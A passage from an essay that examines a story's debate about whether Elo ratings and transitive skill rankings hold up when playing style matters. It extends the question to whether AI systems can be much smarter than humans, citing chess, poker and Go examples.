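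Tessa defends Elo by arguing that ratings can work even if a player's skill isn't a single number. Results between clearly unequal players only have to be "mostly transitive most of the time". This is less than the Elo formula assumes, but it is enough to identify the favourite when the gap is large. Tessa also suggests comparing the moves two players would make in every position. The better player's moves would be stronger in about 90% of positions, even if the other player's were stronger in the rest.

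apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) objects to this picture of move quality. Leading players study particular opponents. They may choose an opening that a computer rates as a third of a pawn worse if they expect the opponent to be unprepared for it. Players also steer games towards positions that suit them, so a weakness in positions they can avoid may never matter. Whether a move is good therefore depends partly on who is sitting across the board. But apriiori accepts that Elo works most of the time and doesn't defend Humman's estimate of his chances.

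A commenter on *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes a similar point with two imaginary chess programs, neither of which ever makes a move that would worsen its result under perfect play. One sets problems that humans find difficult and beats them every time. The other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn and gives its opponent as few chances as possible to go wrong. If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, the second program would be unbeatable, like the equilibrium mixture in rock-paper-scissors, but it would draw with nearly everyone and might never reach a rating of 1000.

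Tessa is right about large gaps, because an advantage in style hardly changes the chances in a lopsided game. If Humman were rated 1500, he would need a stylistic advantage worth about 830 Elo points to have a 40% chance against a player rated 2400.

Commenters disagreed about whether style matters more or less among the best players. One argued that Humman was wrong to expect cycles at the top, citing the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, which implies that cycles become rarer there. Another expected more cycles in elite chess because the players are so close in strength that style can decide who wins.

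These views are compatible if style effects shrink towards the top but differences in strength shrink faster. Suppose style is typically worth 60 points between club players whose ratings differ by 200, and 30 points between champions whose ratings differ by 20. The style effect is smaller between the champions, but it can make the lower-rated one the favourite, whereas 60 points can't overcome the club players' 200-point gap. The strong Lichess players studied by Bertrand and colleagues mostly fitted a single ranking, so such reversals can't be very common in online chess at that level.

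The story then applies the argument to AI. Humman says that intelligence isn't a single line, so nothing can be much smarter than a human. Tessa answers that the same reasoning would show that humans are no smarter than squirrels. This is a good reply, and it doesn't require intelligence to lie on one scale. Even if each of two minds has its own strengths, one can be better than the other at almost everything that matters, and then any reasonable weighting of abilities will rank it higher.

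But chess ratings can't show that such an advantage extends to other tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 in Game Arena would make it a 91% favourite in a chess game, but GPT-5.2 was much better at poker. Several readers of *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* complained that Humman is a caricature, and one argued that nobody influential in AI doubts that machines could become much smarter than people.

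Tessa argues that other masters might find and exploit a master's weaknesses, but a player like Humman could not. The evidence from Go contradicts this, at least for computer programs. Amateurs have beaten KataGo by copying the adversary's ring attack, although discovering the attack took a lot of computing power. apriiori notes that anyone could, in principle, memorise a sequence of moves that beats a particular chess engine, as long as the engine always replies the same way.
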